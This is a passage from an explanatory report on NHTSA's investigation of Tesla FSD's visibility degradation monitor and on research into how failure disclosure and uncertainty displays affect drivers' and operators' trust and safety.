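At first NHTSA asked mainly whether FSD could cope with poor visibility. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency's first set of questions to Tesla, concerned the system's ability to detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. By the time NHTSA closed this preliminary stage in March 2026, the crash count had risen to nine, and the agency had narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this description, a driver-assistance system that cannot detect objects through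 fog might still be acceptable if it detects the problem and warns the driver soon enough.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, seven months before Tesla reported it and started work on the update to its monitor. NHTSA does not say that the crash prompted the update.

Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but it might not have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver acts on it. In the other six, Tesla did not identify a likely effect, and NHTSA's summary does not explain whether the updated monitor would have missed the poor visibility or detected it too late.

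When NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, the next stage of its investigation, it raised concerns about both Tesla's original monitor and the updated version. It did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

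The true number of crashes is uncertain partly because a monitor's misses are hard to find afterwards. A company that searched its records for crashes with a visibility alert would overlook those in which the monitor had failed to give one. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 defines the relevant crashes broadly enough to avoid some of this problem. It includes crashes in which the only evidence of poor visibility is a later assessment or a consumer's allegation. It also includes any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system handed over control just before it.

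### What the July 2026 letter asks

Several of the letter's 24 requests would help show at what point the warning failed. NHTSA asks for general figures on how long FSD takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, and asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. For each crash, it asks how many visibility alerts the car produced on that drive, how long before the crash the last one came, and how fast the car was going at impact.

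Tesla must sort these alerts into visual ones, visual ones with sound, and those the driver does not receive. The last category could help distinguish two failures that need different repairs. If a car recorded no alert, its monitor probably missed the glare. If it recorded an internal alert and displayed nothing, the monitor detected some sign of trouble, but the rules for informing the driver suppressed the alert.

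NHTSA also asks about two versions of the monitor, which it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Both appear to be learned classifiers, because the agency asks how many examples Tesla used to train, validate and test each one, and where Tesla set the cut-off between normal and degraded. It also asks for the counts of true and false alarms and of correct and incorrect silences, the reasons for any adjustment, and the number of examples that showed fog, glare or airborne dust. Without that last number, the counts could mislead in the same way as the test with equal numbers of impaired and healthy pictures.

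Even complete answers from Tesla to NHTSA might not show how often FSD's warnings are correct on the road. That rate depends on how much driving takes place in poor visibility, and NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility. The answers could still show whether Tesla, in its updates since April 2023, accepted more missed detections in return for less false braking, which NHTSA asks about.

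NHTSA also asks how the 2024 change that left the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow and without a chime affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene, and whether drivers can swipe alerts away or turn them off. NHTSA's letter does not give Tesla's reason for the change, but a company would have a motive to make warnings less intrusive if most of them were false.

A red alert with a chime could have helped only when the monitor detected a problem, so it would not have helped a driver whose car never detected the glare. Any information that a system gives about its own condition while it runs can be no more reliable than the monitor that produces it. A driver who has learned to rely on the alert may also assume that all is well when it does not appear.

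Tesla's public statements can strengthen that impression. NHTSA lists 15 claims by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each, it asks whether the claim matches what FSD is designed to do and what it has done, whether it implies more ability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to clarify it. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of FSD in poor visibility. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post whose video said that the system struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also claimed that FSD could react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare".

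A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take over in fog when no alert sounds. But NHTSA doesn't present evidence that the drivers in the nine crashes had read them, and some of the posts date from after the fatal crash. The agency asks for Tesla's assessment of how closely consumers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, along with any research behind it. Studies of calibrated trust need this comparison. NHTSA also wants every manual, message or other material that informs consumers of these limits before or while they use the system.

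### Tesla's position and the outcome so far

Tesla says that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if necessary. Malay Mail reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. Most of what Tesla has told the regulator is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its marked answers permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The marked material included Tesla's assessment of an incident and its internal analysis of how effective FSD is. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version because Tesla's request covered all of it.

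According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" on an earnings call in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The agency has asked for a technical description, test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla has also requested confidentiality for its data on photon counting in low visibility. Better processing could recover detail that a camera has captured but that the usual image discards, but not detail lost where the sun saturated the pixels. A solution for glare would not necessarily help in fog or dust.

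Musk has defended Tesla's decision to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. Electrek disputes this and says that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Musk's argument is about which sensors best guide the car. Radar too noisy for that might still give a monitor reason to doubt a camera that shows an empty road, although stray echoes would add false alarms. Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document may help answer this question. Electrek expects it to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title.

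If the monitor misses a problem, Tesla's design depends on an attentive driver, and the car checks the driver's attention mainly with a cabin camera. That check does not work in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the same glare could impair both the view of the road and the check on the driver who is supposed to compensate.

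NHTSA had raised concerns about this dependence before. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about a feature that could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. She warned that the feature recommended FSD when drivers might be unable to supervise it continuously, which could lead them to rely on it too much.

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. A week before the deadline, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved those to 23 September. The eight included requests for the details of each crash, the thresholds for alerts, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the trade-offs in reducing false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about detection delays, error counts, the yellow alert, public claims and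 consumers' understanding. Both dates have passed, and a Digital Trends timeline that runs to mid-October 2026 lists no recall or other outcome of the visibility investigation after the upgrade in March.

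## Does telling people about failures in advance help?

A degradation monitor can miss glare, so a driver may have to notice the danger without an alert. This is easier if the driver already knows that low sun dazzles the cameras. Carmakers can teach this through a manual, a dealership briefing, or a practice session where the system fails harmlessly. These are all forms of failure disclosure, which is any information people receive about how, when or why a system fails.

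Telling people about failures in advance can affect how much they trust a system, how they use it, and how often they are harmed. It can improve one of these while worsening another, and some of the best-known experiments measured only trust.

### Failures that people expect

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers three different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. According to *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral dissertation that covers the experiment, they used three matched groups of 17 drivers. One group received a correct description, including the situations the system could not handle. Another received an idealised description that omitted them. The third received an over-critical description, which warned of problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

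Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they ran into the system's limits. It also rose in the over-critical group, from a lower starting point. In the idealised group it started slightly higher, then fell throughout the experiment.

The drivers also worked on a visual task while driving, and the experimenters recorded how often they completed it. A driver who expects trouble should look at the road more and complete the task less often. The correctly informed drivers completed it less often when they approached a situation that the system might not handle. The idealised group did so only after a problem had surprised them once. This is evidence about attention, not crashes, but it is encouraging because the first failure on a real road may cause a crash.

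By the end, all three groups had moved towards the same, correct mental model. But the idealised group had lost trust in the system, and its capabilities can't explain the difference because they were the same for everyone. These drivers seem to have trusted it less because it surprised them. They may also have concluded that whoever wrote the description had hidden something, which would damage what Lee and See call trust in the system's purpose. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

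The over-critical group soon forgot the problems it had read about but never met, and by the second drive it was paying less attention in the situations where they were supposed to occur. A driver can't easily distinguish a problem that never occurs, which is harmless to forget, from one that occurs once a year. The 15 drivers in the road study described earlier also forgot limitations they never met. Their trust levelled off after about 185 km, or three and a half hours of driving, and many drivers would not meet thick fog in that distance. The dissertation therefore recommends periodic reminders on the car's display.

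In 2019, researchers at Ulm University published two simulator experiments with a more capable car and a more abrupt failure. The car drove itself on a motorway at Level 3 and overtook other vehicles while participants played a game on a tablet. For some participants, the car malfunctioned partway through: it gave a visual and an audible signal, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre.

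In the first experiment, all 31 participants experienced a harmless malfunction in a practice run, but nobody told them why it happened. Sixteen of them then experienced a malfunction during the main drive. The second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, varied the preparation. About half practised a malfunction and were told that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could cause reflections and glare that interfere with the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. The others were told only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

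| Preparation | People who had the malfunction | Trust before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without a reason (first experiment) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| No practice and no reason (second experiment) | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice and a reason (second experiment) | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped after the malfunction unless participants had received both practice and a reason. The first row suggests that practice alone does not prevent the dip, although the two experiments differed in other ways, including the game and a check on participants' attention. The briefing also did not cause the initial loss of trust that a carmaker might fear. Average trust before the main drive was 5.19 with the briefing and 5.33 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

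The evidence that the briefing prevented the dip in trust is weaker than it looks. The researchers found a significant dip in the uninformed group (p = 0.039) and none in the informed group (p = 0.199), but they did not test whether the two groups differed. With only 11 and 12 people in the groups, the true difference could be small. At the same stage, trust also fell by 0.12 points among informed participants whose car had not malfunctioned, compared with 0.08 points among those whose car had. The researchers suspect that a longer questionnaire at that stage made people more critical, and they called for larger replications.

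Take-over requests had a similar effect in the first experiment. Average trust fell from about 5.5 to 5.3 after the first request and then recovered. After a second request near the end, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among participants who had not experienced a malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.80 among those who had. Trust fell further in both groups by the final rating, one manoeuvre later. Participants had practised a take-over beforehand, so familiarity did not fully prevent a loss of trust here either.

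Neither experiment measured reliance or safety, or compared trust with what the car could do, so it is unclear whether avoiding the dip in trust was a good thing. The car stopped safely, as its designers intended, which could justify steady trust. However, the drive in the first experiment was only about 23 miles long, and a real car that made an emergency stop every 23 miles would justify a lasting loss of trust. Participants' trust returned to its earlier level after one more manoeuvre. They may not have treated one staged failure as evidence of how often the car would fail.

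### Fewer crashes and more needless stops

In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) measured behaviour and crashes as well as trust. They recruited 56 people, of whom 48 finished; the rest dropped out because of simulator sickness or technical problems. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated Level 4 car and held an emergency stop button. Each took two rides of about ten minutes around a university campus. Each full ride included five hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out suddenly, or fog or rain keeping the car from detecting traffic lights in time. A weak version of the system could handle one of the five hazards, and a strong version four.

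Between the rides, an experimenter read out a script about the system's limits. It explained, for example, that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera with a narrow view, and that such cameras recognise objects less well in rain, snow or fog. It also said that the car might detect a person beside a zebra crossing without registering that the person had priority. The script gave reasons because a passenger who knows only the rule "it does not work in fog" would not know what to expect in snow or low sun.

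| | Weak system (21 people), before briefing | After | Strong system (12 people), before briefing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per ride | 0.48 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Crashes per ride | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

All 21 people with the weak system crashed on the first ride, counting running a red light as a crash. After the briefing, eight crashed, but the group stopped the car needlessly more than five times as often as before. With the strong system, the changes in crashes and needless stops were small enough to be due to chance.

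The experiment's scoring gives one way to weigh the extra caution. Participants lost 10,000 points for a crash and 200 for a needless stop. With the weak system, the second ride had on average 0.62 fewer crashes, saving about 6,200 points, and 2.19 more needless stops, losing about 440. If the briefing caused both changes, its benefit would outweigh its harm unless the penalty for a needless stop were above about 2,800 points, over a quarter of the penalty for a crash. Needless stops could be that harmful on a busy road, where an emergency stop may cause a collision from behind.

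But the briefing may not have caused all of this. Participants always heard it just before their second ride, after meeting the hazards on their first, so experience may explain some of the drop in crashes. A control group of 15 tried both systems without a briefing, and their trust did not change between rides. The paper does not report that group's crashes, so the comparison supports the finding on trust better than the finding on safety. The increase in needless stops may also be partly an artefact of ride length. Everyone with the weak system had their first ride cut short by a crash, which left them less time to press the button.

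Before the briefing, people rated their trust in the strong system 21.8 points higher than their trust in the weak one. Afterwards the gap was 5.1 points, although the strong system still handled four times as many hazards. By the usual standard of resolution, the briefing made trust worse. Khastgir and colleagues instead present the result as support for "informed safety", their term for telling drivers about a system's safety limits so that they can adjust their trust.

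Part of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters defined trust. They told participants that trust in the system meant that "it does what it says on the box". A car that struggles in fog meets that definition if the briefing said it would struggle. The ratings may therefore show how predictable people found the car rather than how capable. Participants' behaviour supports this reading, because they would presumably have stopped the weak car less often if they had come to think it more capable.

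The experimenters also asked about trust *with* the system, meaning people's awareness of its limits and ability to adapt to them. This rose from 49.2 to 64.9 for the weak system and from 53.7 to 59.7 for the strong one, but the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Most of the crashes happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all, and some participants complained that the car gave no warnings. Participants had been briefed on what could go wrong, but they still had to judge when it was happening.

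Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer might see an opportunity to sell a weak system with a good briefing. They advise against this because of the needless stops, and suggest using information to compensate for the remaining gaps in a highly capable system.

### How an account of failure can reassure

Explaining why a system fails can also make people rely on it when they shouldn't. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid that gave its own verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, trust and reliance both increased, even when this was unwarranted. The studies involved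 no physical danger, so they did not directly test effects on safety.

There are several plausible reasons for this. Someone who learns that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can blame each error on shadows and go on believing that the aid is basically sound, even if it is wrong on 30% of the slides. A detailed explanation also suggests that the designers understand the problem, and people may assume that they therefore have it under control. Finally, a predicted error confirms the prediction. Khastgir and colleagues cite Lee and See's idea of "good failures", which are predictable and so do little damage to trust.

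The same explanation works as a warning if it helps people decide when to ignore the aid. Suppose half the slides contain strong shadows, and the aid is right on 95% of the slides without them and 45% of those with them. A person working alone is right on 80% of both kinds.

| What the person does | Slides judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 80% |
| Excuses its errors and always follows it | 70% |
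| Follows it only on slides without strong shadows | 87.5% |

The person who always follows the aid does worse than someone with no aid at all, despite having heard a true explanation of its errors. The person who looks for shadows does best, but this strategy depends on being able to see the problem. If the aid's errors came from a pattern too faint for people to perceive, nobody could use this strategy, and the explanation could only reassure them.

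The correct description in Beggiato and Krems's experiment passed this test, because drivers looked up in the right situations. The Ulm briefing is harder to judge, because a driver who sees a white lorry can't easily tell whether its reflections are about to confuse a sensor.

People also need to know how often the system fails. In the shadow example, someone who knows that the aid is right on only 70% of slides, and that they would be right on 80% alone, has a good reason to ignore it even if they can't tell which of its verdicts are wrong. People who are told only the cause of failures have to guess the rate, and other remarks may influence their guess. One of the sample scripts from Khastgir and colleagues advised caution but also said that previous test results had been "extremely positive", which would not fit a system that fails in four hazards out of five.

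Experiments that tell people how accurate an automated aid is have had mixed results. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which people learned a decision aid's accuracy and also received training and feedback on their own performance. Being able to compare the two directly encouraged them to rely on the aid selectively. But Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-detection experiment in which information about an AI system's accuracy led people to over-rely on it, perform worse and become more inclined to answer that cancer was present. The results may differ because an aid's accuracy figure is hard to use without knowing how accurate you are yourself, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

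An accurate average can still be misleading, as the 99.4% figure was in the earlier fog example. A useful disclosure would give the rate for fog separately, along with what the driver should do when fog appears.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested instructions given before a task. People who learned which features of the task an automated aid used to make its recommendations followed the aid more and performed better. As in the soldier studies, learning about the aid increased reliance, but here the extra reliance helped. Trust and compliance were relatively weakly correlated, as in the studies that Patton collected.

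These results suggest that information about how a system works often makes people rely on it more. This helps when the system performs better than they would. To reduce harmful reliance when it performs worse, the information probably has to describe those cases in terms people can recognise while using the system.

### Practising with failures

Knowledge seems to matter more than trust when a failure occurs. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared users and non-users of adaptive cruise control and found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed. The study found no effect of users' trust, but with only 26 participants it could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the finding gives trainers a reason to teach what the system does and to worry less about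 how people feel about it.

There has been little direct evidence that better mental models make driving safer. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, earlier researchers had studied how mental models develop and how they affect trust and acceptance, but seldom how they affect performance and safety. To address this gap, the foundation's project *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies* trained drivers to have either a strong or a weak mental model of adaptive cruise control, then tested them in a simulator.

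Practice can also teach the wrong lesson if the failure is more orderly than a real one. In the Ulm experiments, the car announced its malfunction and then stopped by itself. That prepares drivers for an announced failure but might also teach them that the car always announces its failures. To prepare drivers for glare, a simulator could let the car drive towards a stationary vehicle while the steering and display remain normal. The Air France 447 co-pilots' simulator practice was also more orderly than the real failure.

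Another problem is that a training session has to include several failures to be worth the time, so drivers may leave it expecting trouble every few minutes. They might stop the car needlessly at first, as people did after the briefing about the weak system. If months then pass without a failure, that experience will weaken the training's effect. A reminder that appears when fog is forecast, or when the route heads into low sun, would come closer to when the driver needs it than one on a fixed schedule.

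Khastgir and colleagues note that drivers don't read manuals and that dealers rarely explain a system's limits well. They suggest virtual tours at the dealership, short videos and voice assistants, but say that these still need to be evaluated. Researchers make sure that every participant in an experiment receives the information, whereas a carmaker's disclosure reaches only the people who look at it.

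### Asking what the system would do

A manual covers only the situations its writers thought to include. Another option is to let users ask the system their own questions. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, includes this among its levels. The standard has separate scales for different groups, such as accident investigators and members of the public, and the scale for users runs from 0 to 5.

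| Level | What the user has |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Information about how the system works and how it behaves in example situations, as in a manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation in which the user can rehearse |
| 3 | A way to ask why the system has just done something |
| 4 | A way to ask what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the circumstances |

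The descriptions Beggiato and Krems gave their drivers resemble level 1, and the practice run at Ulm resembles level 2. Level 3 covers explanations given after an event. Level 4 could be especially useful for anomalies, because a driver could ask before setting out what the car would do if a vehicle had stopped ahead and the sun was low.

A good answer would be that the cameras might not detect the vehicle and an alert might not sound, so the driver should be ready to brake. It would be bad to answer that the car brakes for stationary vehicles, which would sound convincing because the designers intended it and it is usually true. To give the good answer, the system needs accurate information about its own failures, such as the distances at which it detected stationary vehicles in tests with glare. If the designers never ran those tests, the system would lack reliable information and would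 repeat their mistaken assumptions to the driver.

Level 4 also depends on the user asking the right question. Someone who doesn't know that the car relies on cameras has little reason to ask about the sun, so they would first need the sort of information given at level 1. A high level on the scale describes the kind of explanation a system offers but doesn't show that it improves people's decisions, and the soldier studies suggest that it might make them worse.

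### What makers must tell users

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply clear instructions that the organisations and professionals using the systems can understand. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and robustness, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them or create risks. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not directly require these instructions for cars, because it leaves most vehicle requirements to the separate rules on vehicle approval.

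UN Regulation 171 is more relevant to drivers. It has been in force since September 2024 and covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it can require carmakers to meet it before selling such a system. Besides the manual, carmakers must provide free and easily accessible information about what the system can do, its limits and what the driver has to do. They must also not mislead drivers about its abilities.

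Both sets of rules govern what information the maker supplies, and under either one a maker can meet its duty to inform without testing whether users understood. NHTSA has at least asked Tesla how well consumers' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility. Before selling a system, a carmaker could test this by giving new drivers the manual, asking them to rate how the car would cope in a dozen situations, much as Walker and colleagues did, and comparing the ratings with the car's test results. It could then put the same drivers in a simulator with low sun ahead and record whether they look up from a second task before the camera stops detecting the vehicle in front.

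## Does showing the system's uncertainty while it runs help?

A driver may have forgotten what the manual said about glare by the time the sun is low, but an uncertainty display continuously shows how confident the system is, or how well its sensors are working. The driver can then see confidence fall before anything goes wrong. However, the display can't show a problem that the degradation monitor has missed.

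Displays that show a system's uncertainty while it runs have mostly led to safer driving and flying in simulators. They raised the trust people reported in some experiments and lowered it in others. They can also take effort to watch. Few of the experiments tested what people do when the display is wrong.

### What to show, and how

In low sun, a car could display the health of its front camera, its overall confidence in its driving, or its uncertainty about a grey shape ahead. Camera health indicates the cause, but the driver must work out the consequences. Overall confidence suggests when to look up but not where to look. Marking the uncertain shape shows the driver where to look, but the car can only mark what it detects, so it would not mark a vehicle that glare hides completely. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty on Display* that the screens in Waymo's taxis and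 in Teslas running FSD already show some uncertainty about objects. An animal may appear as a dog, a cat or a deer, or only as an ambiguous white dot.

More detail can make a display harder to use. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) concluded from a simulator study that designers need to pay particular attention to workload when they show uncertainty separately for each driving function. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

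The designer also has to choose a scale, which could be a symbol that is on or off, a row of bars, or a percentage. A symbol is the easiest to read, but someone has to decide when it lights up. Blommer, Curry and colleagues, in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, tested notifications for periods when the automation performs below its best but not badly enough to switch off. They call the choice of threshold essentially a policy decision, because it depends on how one weighs the benefits and drawbacks of keeping the automation on. A percentage needs no threshold, but a driver might read "80%" as the chance of a safe trip when it only measures the software's confidence about one object.

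Most of the displays in these experiments are visual, and a driver can't look at the road and the instrument cluster at the same time. Vibration and sound can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. Designers can also make a visual signal easier to take in at a glance. When Kunze asked people to sort visual signals by how much uncertainty they suggested, they ordered changes in colour and animation consistently.

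### Pilots with an icing aid

The user in the earlier fog example knew only the system's average success rate. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether pilots who know only this do better when they also have current information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network decision aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also received continually updated information about its confidence.

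The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can need opposite corrections, so a pilot who starts with the wrong one has to abandon it quickly.

The result supports showing confidence case by case, at least to experts with a lot of practice. Over 28 approaches, the pilots had many chances to compare the display with what happened next, but the owner of a new car might see its confidence drop only a few times in the first year.

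### Drivers in fog and snow

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, studied 34 drivers who searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway at 70 mph. Fog changed the visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres down to about 90. One group had a stylised heart in the instrument cluster that beat faster as the fog thickened, from 50 to 140 beats per minute. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. After about 20 minutes, in the thickest fog, the car issued a take-over request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

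Eye-tracking showed that the group with the heartbeat shifted its attention before the request. Between the last 40 seconds of clear weather and the 40 seconds of thick fog that followed, these drivers moved about 22 percentage points of their attention away from the tablet, mostly to the road. The group without the heartbeat did not significantly change where it looked, although the same fog was visible through the windscreen. Drivers in that group had learned in the introduction that the automation could fail, but evidently did not take the fog as a reason to watch it more closely. With the heartbeat, drivers made that connection. The red flash may have helped by drawing the eye even if a driver had forgotten what the heartbeat meant.

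The drivers with the heartbeat also took over more safely. Researchers often measure this with the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. The lowest value during a manoeuvre shows how close the vehicles came to a crash. This minimum averaged 2.8 seconds with the heartbeat and 1.6 seconds without it (p = 0.032). Drivers with the heartbeat also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, compared with 2.5 for drivers without it.

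However, the drivers with the heartbeat did not first react significantly faster (2.1 seconds compared with 2.4). They probably benefited by choosing a better response. To avoid the stopped vehicle safely, a driver also had to notice another vehicle passing on the right. Earlier in the drive, the experimenters had frozen a similar scene, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic. The drivers with the heartbeat answered more of those questions correctly.

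In an experiment by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), 59 drivers used an automated car in simulated snow. Some saw a row of seven bars showing how well the car could drive itself. According to Kunze and colleagues, these drivers took over from the car faster than the others, even though they spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks. If they looked away mainly when the bars showed that the car could drive itself well, they were using the display as its designers would hope, to decide when to watch the road.

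Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler display, a schematic face with an uncertain expression that appeared in unclear situations. Their drivers also had other tasks, and the automation was highly reliable in some drives and less so in others. When it failed, drivers who had the face kept a longer time to collision than those who did not. They were also more aware of the situation and knew more about the automation's fallibility.

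### Trust can rise or fall while safety improves

Colley and colleagues found that the uncertain face raised trust in the automation and the seven bars lowered it. Neither change by itself shows whether trust became better calibrated.

| Display | Stated trust | Attention | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain face | Higher | Better awareness of the situation | Longer time to collision when the automation failed |
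| Seven bars | Lower | More time looking away from the road | Faster take-over |
| Heartbeat | Fell as fog thickened | Moved from the tablet to the road | Longer time to collision, similar reaction time |

Driving improved with all three displays, regardless of how they affected trust. A carmaker that chose between them based on trust ratings would keep the face and drop the bars, without evidence that the face was safer.

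The heartbeat experiment gives the most useful evidence on trust because drivers rated their trust repeatedly during the drive. Among drivers with the heartbeat, trust fell as visibility fell, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. Trust barely changed among the others. It is harder to tell whether trust fell by the right amount. The experimenters based the heart rate on visibility, and the car failed only once, so there was no measured success rate at each fog level to compare with trust.

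The face may explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. Kunze and colleagues had expected a human-like display to increase trust when uncertainty was low, but their heartbeat display did not. They suggest that only features people readily recognise as human, such as faces, have this effect. If so, a face might make a car seem more trustworthy whatever its expression, which would be a drawback when the car is about to fail.

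Colley and colleagues used an algorithm to design the display. In an online study, 74 people rated displays of what a car had detected and what it planned to do. For many of them, the algorithm used these ratings to adjust settings such as size and transparency, to achieve high trust, high perceived safety and low cognitive load. Trust, predictability and perceived safety all improved among those whose displays the algorithm kept adjusting over three days.

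But this method counts more trust as an improvement, regardless of how well the car drives. An algorithm with that goal would tend to select a reassuring display over one that rightly makes people uneasy in fog. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for subjective ratings has shortcomings.

### Sharing what the system only half knows

A monitoring system often has only partial information, such as that a vehicle is ahead but not which lane it is in. A designer can withhold this information until it is certain or convey it along with the uncertainty. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology with the Honda Research Institute, compared the two approaches. Fourteen people drove a simulator manually while wearing a belt with 16 small vibrating motors. The belt vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from, and more strongly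 as the time to collision shortened.

In the main test, drivers could see only 33 metres through fog while trying to keep to 120 km/h, and they came up behind vehicles travelling at 80 km/h. In one version, the belt did not vibrate until the system had identified the other vehicle's lane, which happened at 33 metres. In another, it started at a time to collision of nine seconds, or about 100 metres with the gap closing by 11 metres a second, and the vibration swept back and forth across the directions of both lanes. A further version indicated the exact lane from the start.

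| What the belt did | Distance at first signal | Average lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed still until the lane was known | 33 metres | 1.2 seconds |
| Swept across both lanes until the lane was known | About 100 metres | 2.6 seconds |
| Indicated the exact lane throughout | About 100 metres | 3.9 seconds |

The sweeping signal more than doubled the safety margin compared with waiting, though drivers did better still and reported less workload when the belt identified the lane. The gain over waiting came mainly from learning early that a vehicle was there. Withholding imperfect information can therefore be worse than passing it on, but the result doesn't show that expressing doubt is useful in itself.

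Drivers found the sweeping signal more useful when they needed it. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in fog but only 0.16 in rain, when the machine was uncertain but they could see well. One driver could not tell whether the belt was meant to express uncertainty. Another wanted such a belt but would "probably be tempted to drive faster", which could reduce the extra margin.

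This experiment did not involve automated driving, so it didn't test how the signal affects someone who has handed over control. Driessen notes that other researchers have communicated uncertainty through vibration and smell. Designers could switch off the belt when the driver can see well, but Driessen warns that the driver may then not know whether a still belt means the road is clear or that the belt is off.

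### Showing it always, or only when someone relies too much

People may stop noticing a display that is always on. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, instead tested showing a cue only when a person seems to rely on the system too much.

The method has to detect overtrust without asking people about it, so it compares the system's probability of succeeding at the next task with the person's probability of succeeding alone. If the system is less likely to succeed and the person still chooses it, the method counts this as a sign of overtrust. If the system is more likely to succeed and the person works alone, the method counts this as undertrust. The experiment tested only overtrust, and a cue appeared when a person made the wrong choice in at least two of three tasks, including the current one.

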